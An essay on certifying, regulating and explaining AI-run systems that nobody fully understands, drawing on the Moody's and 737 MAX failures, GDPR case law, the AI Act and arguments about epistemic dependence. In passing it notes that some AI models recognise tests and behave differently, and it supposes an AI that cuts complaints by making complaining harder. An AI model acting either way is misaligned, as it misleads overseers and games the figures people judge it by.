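Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but their example is easy to check. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this danger by starting from existing tests and proving theorems about the compiled programs rather than about an AI's description of them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likes this approach but points out that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants everyone to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the verified properties instead.

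A certifier therefore doesn't need to read 180 million lines, but does need to understand the theorem and its assumptions. That is harder than reading Mathlib's one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and harder still when the theorem is about a neural network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks that help drones avoid other aircraft. One was that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. They could write this as a precise theorem because the network's five inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. An equivalent theorem for a network that identifies runways in camera images would have to define a runway in terms of pixels.

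### What an auditor signs

An auditor can certify how a company manages AI without judging the AI's outputs. An auditor who certifies a bank under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, attests that the bank has procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and handling complaints, and that it follows them. The audit could reveal that nobody reviewed the last update to a loan model. But a bank could follow every procedure and still use a model that rejects applicants it should approve.

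AI can do some of the auditor's work, so it is important to say who checked what. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had searched 281 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible security flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside reviewers checked 1,900 of them and found that 1,726 were real. An auditor could attest that about 91% of the checked reports were right. The other 21,119 might be about as reliable if the sample was random, but the reviewers may have started with the clearest or most serious cases. The figure also does not measure how many flaws the model missed.

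AI could also help with tracing. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using language models to handle the many regulations that engineers now trace largely by hand. An auditor could check a sample of the model's links, and the model might catch some that tired people miss. But engineers who make the links themselves have to think about why each piece of a design is there, and a complete set of links from a model would no longer show that anyone had done so.

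### Mortgage ratings

Certifiers failed badly before AI, and lack of understanding was only part of the reason. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. Investors with the safest claims were paid first, so they lost money only if many borrowers defaulted.

Suppose a pool holds two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a claim on the pool loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the same fall in house prices would ruin both borrowers, the chance is 10%. The claim's safety depends almost entirely on how the defaults are connected, and past data may not show that connection if house prices have been rising.

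The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. It had misjudged them partly because it did not understand their risks. Its models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, and it had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime mortgages until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

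The agencies also had bad incentives, because the banks that created the securities chose which agency to pay and could go to a rival if they expected a low rating. In a message the SEC published in 2008, a rating analyst complained that the firm's model didn't capture half the risk of a deal, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A better model might have corrected honest mistakes about house prices, but it would not have helped this analyst, who already knew the model was inadequate.

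### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The program was simple, but it relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated. An international review panel found in 2019 that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for the FAA to recognise what the system could do.

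People at Boeing understood MCAS better than the FAA did. According to a 2020 US House committee report, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor would make MCAS dangerous. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

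Boeing also had an incomplete understanding of how pilots would react. It assumed that they would respond to an unexpected activation within about four seconds, but the House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing could have learned more about response times by testing more pilots, without learning anything new about the software.

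Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. This is a sensible remedy for a case like MCAS, where someone at the company could have explained the danger. But the developer of a neural network may have no such explanation to disclose, and would still have an incentive to present its test results favourably.

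### What regulators ask for now

A 2022 law lets the FDA approve some changes to a medical device in advance, and the agency published final guidance on applying it to AI in December 2024. The company describes the changes it plans, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. For example, a company that wants to retrain a scan-reading network on images from new machines might specify the test images and a minimum accuracy. The FDA can judge that plan without understanding the network, but it has to trust that the test images resemble those of later patients. It needs staff who can assess whether they do. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said the cuts wouldn't affect reviewers.

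Aviation is moving more slowly. In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leave generative AI for later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's earlier guidance suggests that certification might change so that developers define the conditions in which a network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Reviewers would then trace requirements to data instead of to individual weights. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, which is a plan and not a set of rules, treats systems that finish learning before use separately from those that keep learning in flight, since the latter could change after testing.

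US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, still recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's models. But it says that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. It also recommends looking at risks across models, such as shared assumptions.

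The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these technologies.

On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its bank examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), using the US government's new term for AI. The OCC's framework (2026) covers generative AI and agents, and suggests classifying systems by how much harm they could do and how much freedom they have, instead of by how sophisticated they are. A simple program that can send payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This lets examiners set priorities without understanding every model, though they still have to judge whether the controls on the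 risky ones work. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved it. The framework doesn't set expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published a list of questions that examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). An examiner with no training in machine learning could use such a list to notice that a test is missing, but not to judge whether the bank's answers make sense.

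### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should often favor accurate systems over explainable ones. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium because trials show they work, without fully understanding how. Doctors have also given harmful treatments because they were confident in theories about how those treatments worked.

But a trial shows only what happened under its own conditions. An antibiotic that cured nearly everyone thirty years ago may fail today because the bacteria have changed. The conditions in which an AI model is used can also change, and much faster. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues used patients at the University of Michigan's hospital to test a widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much less accurate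 than its developer had reported. The same hospital had switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused too many false alarms.

Supporters of testing can point out that the hospital noticed the false alarms without understanding the model. Laboratories deal with resistant bacteria the same way, by retesting the drugs. Understanding the model wouldn't have let anyone predict the pandemic, either. When a tool's mistakes show up within days and staff can switch it off, frequent retesting is probably a better safeguard than an explanation.

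Retesting is a much weaker safeguard when failures are rare or happen everywhere at once. The mortgage ratings had a good record until house prices fell across the country, and by then investors had bought the securities. Some AI models, unlike drugs, can also recognise a test and behave differently. In such cases a regulator needs to know what a system's good record depends on, which may take much less than a full explanation of how the system works. An examiner in 2006 didn't have to follow every calculation in a rating model to ask what would happen if house prices fell in every state.

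## What do laws require AI-run systems to explain?

Some laws require explanations for the person affected, and others for the organisation using the system, its regulator or the general public. These readers need different things. An examiner can ask a bank what its lending model would do if house prices fell, while a customer the model has just turned down mostly wants to know why and whether they can do anything about it.

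### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which aren't binding on their own, so lawyers argued for years about whether anyone had a right to one.

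The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that EU law requires companies to explain automated decisions about people. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software had rated her as unable to pay. The agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a very good credit score, which can't have been the reason for the refusal. It argued that its method was a trade secret.

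An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court said the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it gave to each fact. The expert said it should also list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

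The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex they are. The judges suggested that for a credit score, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

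The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a merely plausible story about equal weights would not comply. But an agency could give the kind of answer the judges suggested without understanding its own model. It could rerun a neural network with CK's data slightly changed, find that two more years at the same address would have been enough, and truthfully tell her so. Neither CK nor the agency would know why time at an address affects the network's output. Such answers can also mislead people about what to do next. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one fact in real life often changes others. An applicant who is told to earn more might find a better-paid job, then lose points for having just started it.

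The court ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets outweigh the right of access. Under a system like this, the judges in the Loomis case could have examined the COMPAS formula even if Loomis never saw it.

The right covers only automated decisions. In 2023 the same court made it harder for companies to avoid by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 still doesn't apply when an employer's manager looks at a program's ranking and then makes a real choice.

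### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons when they reject an applicant, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the complexity of their algorithm doesn't excuse them from this duty.

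According to the official commentary on the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender's letter can list "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of finding the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. People who only just passed average 30 and 16, so the applicant's bigger shortfall is in income, by 10 points to 6. All applicants average 31 and 26, so by that comparison the bigger shortfall is in credit history, by 16 points to 11. A lender giving a single reason could truthfully cite either, and the applicant might spend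 a year trying to improve the wrong factor.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers the organisations that buy and use AI. Article 13 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that describe the systems' accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, guard against trusting them too readily, and override or stop them. A company that buys a program to rank job applicants should therefore learn when the rankings are unreliable, though nobody has to tell it why the program ranks one person above another.

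Suppliers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, who can demand the source code if documents and tests don't settle whether a system complies.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk use of AI can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the part AI played in it. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even if a person made the final decision.

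Most of these duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 86's start date is less clear because it belongs to a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14. It may already formally apply, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, and the rules for that classification are also delayed.

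*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that the amendment's delay doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. That notice is useful, but it doesn't explain anything the system does.

### Public registers

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The UK introduced a standard form for this in November 2021, and it is now compulsory for government departments and for public bodies that deal directly with the public, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 published records by April 2026, up from just over 70 in May 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that, by the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March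 2025. Tools they overlooked or adopted later may be missing.

The number of records is a poor measure of how much the public can learn about the most important decisions. The *Algorithmic transparency records* describe a program that estimates which prisoners may become violent, but also one that looks for misuse of the tax authority's logo.

The Dutch register is larger. Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025) dates it to 2022, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. But when the country's Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Many of the systems didn't have to be registered, and 167 were still experiments.

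China's register covers companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion. Since March 2022, they have had to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The first public list, released in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public sees only a short description of each algorithm, while the regulator also gets a longer self-assessment.

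### New York's hiring law

The best evidence on whether disclosure requirements work comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using such software to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't ban software that falls below that level.

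In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these disclosures from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same program while only one has to audit it. Publishing is also risky, because a bad audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish theirs.

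Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit available as of November 2024. They found 44 reports and estimated that only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had one.

The city did little to find out who was missing. By September 2024, it had taken no enforcement action and some employers had stopped using the software, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). New York State's auditors later rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed. They found at least 17 problems, where the city had found one, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

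Better enforcement would produce more audits, but an audit is a form of verification that reports averages for groups, so a rejected applicant can't learn from it what went wrong. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits, let alone use them.

### Do explanations help the people who get them?

People can learn from a good explanation if they have time to explore it. In a 2019 experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, participants learned how an algorithm judged university applications. Those who could change an applicant's details and see the new result understood the algorithm better than those who read a fixed explanation, but they took longer and trusted it no more than before. This supports the Court of Justice's suggestion to show people how different data would change a decision, especially if companies let them change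 the data themselves.

Shorter explanations may mainly make people more accepting. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems each, and gave some of them a non-technical explanation. The explanation made people slightly more willing to let the systems decide, mostly by improving their attitude, as a good advertisement could, rather than by changing their beliefs about the systems.

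There is less evidence on whether explanations help people contest decisions. Experiments have mostly measured whether people think a decision is fair. In a better test, researchers would give people some correct decisions and some mistaken ones, and count how often an explanation led them to appeal the mistaken ones.

### The case against relying on transparency

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale predicted some of these problems in 2017, in a paper subtitled *Why a 'Right to an Explanation' Is Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For*. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people rights that few have the time, money or expertise to use. Individual explanations can also fail to reveal harm to a group. For example, a woman who learns why a program rejected her doesn't learn that it rejects most women. Edwards and Veale preferred duties that don't depend on individual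 complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

CK's case supports both sides. It took her more than five years and several courts to establish what a company must tell her about a €10 phone contract, and hardly anyone else would have kept going. But the resulting ruling applies to companies across the EU. Individual rights can protect many people if a few people use them, as long as the results are public, which the Robodebt tribunal's rulings were not.

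Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader objection in *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016. They argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it or having the power to change it. Disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody can act on it, and an organisation can hide an awkward fact by publishing too much. They recommended examining how people, institutions and software work together, not just the software itself.

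New York's experience supports them, since the city required employers to publish ratios but set no limit on those ratios. One reply is that disclosure should therefore be combined with enforcement, not abandoned. Another is that specialists can read the records for everyone else. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the UK government, found that members of the public wanted full information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. That seems reasonable, as long as somebody pays the specialists and the records are detailed enough to expose a mistake.

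### Stronger rules and what they cost

For certain decisions, a government could ban models that nobody can explain, as France already does in part. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that officials may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. The officials must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result.

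A ban can make officials' decisions less accurate. Suppose a benefits agency decides a million claims a year, and a neural network gets 2% of them wrong while a simple set of rules gets 3% wrong. Banning the network causes 10,000 more mistakes. The ban might still be worthwhile, because people can challenge rules they can read. If claimants got a third of the rules' 30,000 mistakes corrected and none of the network's 20,000, either system would leave 20,000 wrong decisions in place. A ban sacrifices little accuracy where simple models are about as accurate, as Rudin found for predicting new arrests, but in reading medical scans the lost accuracy could lead to deaths.

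Another proposal is to require a person who can give reasons for each decision. If an official spent 15 minutes on each of the agency's million claims, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 150 full-time staff. Limiting the rule to refusals would take much less time. A harder problem is that the official might not really be deciding. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect of them. An official who can't follow the model may approve its answer and then think of a respectable reason, so the claimant gets a post-hoc explanation from a human. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

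Governments could also pay public bodies to study and explain important systems. The European Commission opened a European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023 to help it investigate large online platforms. New York's state auditors showed how much a second set of public investigators can add, although they checked whether companies had complied, not how the software worked. Explaining the software would require scarcer and more expensive staff, whom AI companies also want to hire, and legal access to models that the companies keep secret. A public body could study only a few systems a year, and would have to repeat the work when a supplier replaced one. But it could publish its findings, so someone in CK's position might not need a lawyer.

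## Is this a real loss or ordinary division of labour?

Explaining AI-run systems costs money and sometimes means accepting less accuracy, so it matters what people lose without the explanations. One view is that they lose very little, because everyone already depends on experts they can't check, and depending on a reliable AI system may be no different.

### Ninety-nine physicists

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of dependence against the old ideal that rational people think for themselves. Hardwig believed that relativity is correct, but he had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the evidence.

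Such a belief can still be rational. A patient may have good reasons to think that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis. The patient's reasons concern the doctor's training and inquiries, not the disease. Hardwig argued that these are often the best reasons available, because patients who insisted on judging the medical evidence themselves would form cruder and less reliable beliefs. Patients can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's expertise can tell whether the objections are good.

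Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the groups that analysed it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had contradicted it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

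Hilary Putnam made a similar point about language in 1975. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use the word "elm" to refer to elms because other speakers could tell the trees apart. Most people who buy gold rings can't test the metal either.

In 1990 Philip Kitcher showed that a community can gain when its members disagree about how to proceed. Suppose ten scientists could use either of two methods. If all ten use the better one, they have a 65% chance of success. If only five use it, their chance falls to 60%, but the other five have a 30% chance with the worse method. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%, and nobody has to master both. AI could help such a community, though the advantage would disappear if all ten scientists took the same model's advice.

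### Is a good record enough for science?

Philosophers of science often distinguish trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, such as a climber's reliance on a rope. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that scientists have to trust one another in this stronger sense. On that view, they may use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen worries that, for some AI systems, no such person exists.

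Ortmann replied in *Of opaque oracles* (2025) with the example of AlphaFold 2. Biologists can rely on it, Ortmann argued, without anyone knowing everything the network picked up in training, as long as good tests show that it is reliable for the job at hand and trustworthy people run those tests. Beisbart similarly thinks that AlphaFold 2's record seems to justify believing its next prediction. Zakharova goes further, arguing that its predictions can be scientific knowledge even if people don't know the principles behind them, because scientists collectively know how to use the predictions.

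Scientists have mostly behaved as if Ortmann were right. *Scientific slop* (2026) points out that researchers worldwide adopted AlphaFold without any ethics panel asking whether people should keep predicting protein structures themselves. The later outcry over DeepMind's initial restrictions on access to AlphaFold 3 was about whether others could reproduce the results. This behaviour shows what scientists find useful, which may not include everything they would regret losing.

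Human experts can't always explain their judgements either. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people's minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves, and suggests weighing the quality of an answer against the effort of checking how someone reached it. A radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say exactly what gave it away, and hospitals employ such people because they are usually right. Voters and shoppers also judge by results. They can dismiss a government after prices rise, or stop buying a brand of car that breaks down, without knowing what went wrong.

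### Someone to ask

Hardwig's defence of experts requires that a chain of people relying on each other end with someone who has the evidence. AI may not meet this condition. With AlphaFold, the chain ends with the people who tested it. They have evidence that its predictions are usually right, but they don't have the reasons for any particular prediction. If a biologist doubts one structure, the testers can report how often the model is right about similar proteins. A colleague who had found the structure by experiment could show the measurements and discuss what might have gone wrong.

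Responsibility is easier to preserve, because a hospital can sue the supplier of a faulty model even if none of the supplier's engineers can explain the fault. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to reject an expert's view if they suspected bias or dishonesty. Colleagues can expose bias in a human expert's argument by examining it, but if nobody can follow a model's argument, people can look for bias only in its results.

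*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes that people should treat a reliable AI system's answer as one reason among others, instead of letting it replace their own judgment. This would keep them in practice and give them grounds for overruling the system. But it could make decisions worse. Suppose an AI system reads 98% of scans correctly and a doctor reads 90% correctly, each scan has only two possible readings, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI system is right about 84% of the time. The doctor should therefore overrule it only with a good reason, such as knowing that the patient moved during the scan.

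Doctors' independent opinions would still be useful for checking the system. If five doctors repeat one model's answer, their agreement is no better evidence than the answer alone. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* likewise argues that experts should think for themselves even if other people needn't.

### Intellectual debt

The internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, gives another reason to worry about answers that work but that nobody can explain. People who use them take on *intellectual debt*, because they get the benefit now and leave the explanation for later. Zittrain thinks this is often worthwhile and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he sees a problem when the debts add up.

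Zittrain's example is drug interactions. Suppose doctors use 100 drugs and don't know how any of them works. To find out which are dangerous together, they would have to test 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three. Each new drug would add at least 100 more pairs. If pharmacologists knew which liver enzymes break down each drug, they could predict many of the dangerous pairs from about 100 facts, because two drugs that compete for an enzyme can build up in the body. They would miss some interactions, but would have a much better idea of what to test. Zittrain notes that in practice people often discover interactions only after the drugs are on sale and patients have been harmed.

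This is a serious problem for the view that reliability is enough. Testing one model shows how well it works under the test conditions. Once a hundred models use each other's outputs, those conditions may no longer hold, and there are far too many combinations to test.

Unexplained systems can also fail in surprising ways. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with full confidence. The classifier's good record on ordinary photos had not revealed this weakness.

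Zittrain recommends keeping a "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained answers. It would help researchers decide which answers to explain first, though it wouldn't explain any by itself. Universities could hold copies of otherwise secret algorithms and data once enough of the public depended on them.

Explaining something that people already use can also produce new knowledge. *Starting at Go*, an article about AlphaFold, compares the system's predictions to Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets accurately before anyone could explain them. Newton's explanation also covered tides and falling objects, which Kepler's laws did not. The article's more comforting example is X-rays, which doctors used to great effect long before physicists could fully explain them.

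### Reports that nobody could defend

*Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that people now take on intellectual debt without really deciding to. A hospital or a credit bureau once had to buy a system, fit it into its work and choose what to ask it. Now anyone can take on this debt while writing an essay or a report. Teachers and managers have long treated such documents as evidence that their authors understood the subject. If the documents no longer show this, an institution could go on producing good reports while fewer and fewer of its staff could defend them, and it might not notice until it needed someone to do so.

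The evidence for a real loss is still thin. O'Sullivan cites an MIT experiment in which 54 people, mostly students, wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it, and recordings of their brain activity suggested they were less engaged. We can learn something from these results about writing essays with ChatGPT, but not much about whether a bank or a ministry will run out of experts over twenty years.

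Universities may be losing expertise in mathematics. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. Park blames budget cuts, reorganisation and the belief that there is no need to pay people for work machines can do. Nobody decided to give up the ability to understand mathematics, but Park warns that it takes years to train a mathematician and generations to build an intellectual tradition.

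Park's best example of why this matters is a small neural network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers discovered that the network was turning addition into rotation around a circle. They could see this only because they already knew the mathematics. People without that training would have learned much less from the same access to the network.

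### Four objections to keeping science human

Heidari and Mohseni think science should preserve human understanding even if AI becomes better than people at research. Some of their replies to objections would persuade a sceptic, but others would persuade only readers who already agree that human understanding is one of science's main aims.

Critics might object that people will die while scientists try to understand a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules let doctors use a treatment before anyone understands it. This deals with the delay, but explaining the cure still costs money, and a funder who can afford only one team must choose between explaining the first cure and looking for a second. Heidari and Mohseni admit this cost remains, and say the value of understanding justifies it. A funder who doubts that value might be more persuaded by Zittrain's example of drug interactions,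 which shows how an explanation can save lives.

They reply to the objection that scientists have always depended on other people's knowledge by arguing that those people could answer questions and be held responsible. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but insist that science also aims at understanding. They therefore largely concede Ortmann's point, which was about when scientists may rely on an AI system, and the remaining disagreement is about what science is for.

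Perhaps AI systems could join the scientific community, and their understanding would then count too. Heidari and Mohseni object that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it. That seems too strong, because patients benefit from a surgeon's understanding without sharing it, and could benefit from an AI system's in the same way. Their more convincing objection is that, at present, AI systems have no reputations at stake and a profession can't discipline them as it can its members. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this could change.

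The last objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time, as when they stop doing calculations that software can do for them. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the software's developers. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the checking too. This is their best reply, because people who disagree about what science is for can still investigate whether it is true.

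But people also lose knowledge without AI, as when the US weapons programme lost the ability to make Fogbank, and AI can add to human understanding. It has already helped people shorten the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and begin to explain it. Researchers could test whether AI is causing a net loss by counting, every few years, how many important results in each field at least one person can explain. The labels Heidari and Mohseni propose for scientific papers would make this much easier.

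### Controlling what you don't understand

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people can't correct what they don't understand. Park makes a similar claim about government, writing that "a system that nobody understands is a system that nobody can govern". Both claims are too broad, because people control many things they don't understand. A rider can steer a horse without knowing how its muscles work, and James Watt's 1788 governor regulated the speed of steam engines decades before physicists had a theory of heat engines. It used two spinning balls that rose as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve.

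Governors didn't always work, though. On some later engines, the speed kept swinging up and down instead of settling. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically when a governor would be stable. Engineers had managed for eighty years without that theory, but it helped explain why a method that worked on one engine could fail on another.

Governments can control institutions in a similar way. Under a 1989 law, New Zealand's government agreed an inflation target with the head of the central bank and could dismiss the head if the bank missed it. Ministers needed to know what inflation rate they wanted and to have an inflation figure that the bank didn't produce, but they didn't need to understand the bank's economic models. Inflation had often been above 10% in the 1980s and fell to around 2% within a few years of the law, though a recession probably contributed.

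Judging by results works badly when people can't tell what caused them. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that 2.8 million Americans voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Others dispute how much such events affect elections, but when a government does lose votes over the weather, the loss doesn't teach it how to govern better.

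It also fails if the damage appears too late to undo, or if the system can influence the figures people judge it by. An AI system rewarded for reducing complaints to a benefits office might make complaining harder. Officials could catch this without understanding the system's inner workings, perhaps by surveying people who had not complained, but they are more likely to think of doing so if they understand how benefits offices work. Likewise, in the gradual disempowerment argument, GDP keeps rising while people lose influence, so a government that watched only GDP would see no reason to act.

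Control therefore doesn't always depend on understanding the mechanism. People need to know what they want and whether their measurements show it, and they need an alternative if the system fails. An office that has closed its training programme and lost its experienced staff may know that its AI system is doing a bad job and still be unable to switch it off.

### What if AI were reliably on our side?

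People might want to understand AI-run systems because understanding is valuable in itself, because it helps them find and repair errors, or because they need it to govern themselves. AI systems would be reliably aligned if they pursued human aims and people had good evidence of this. Heidari and Mohseni think that finding and repairing errors would then matter less as a reason, but that the other two reasons would matter just as much.

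Understanding would clearly still be valuable for its own sake. People still study chess although computers play it far better, and many mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true even though AI has already helped to prove it. This is a good reason to fund teaching and research, much as governments fund music, but a weaker reason to withhold a more accurate medical system from patients.

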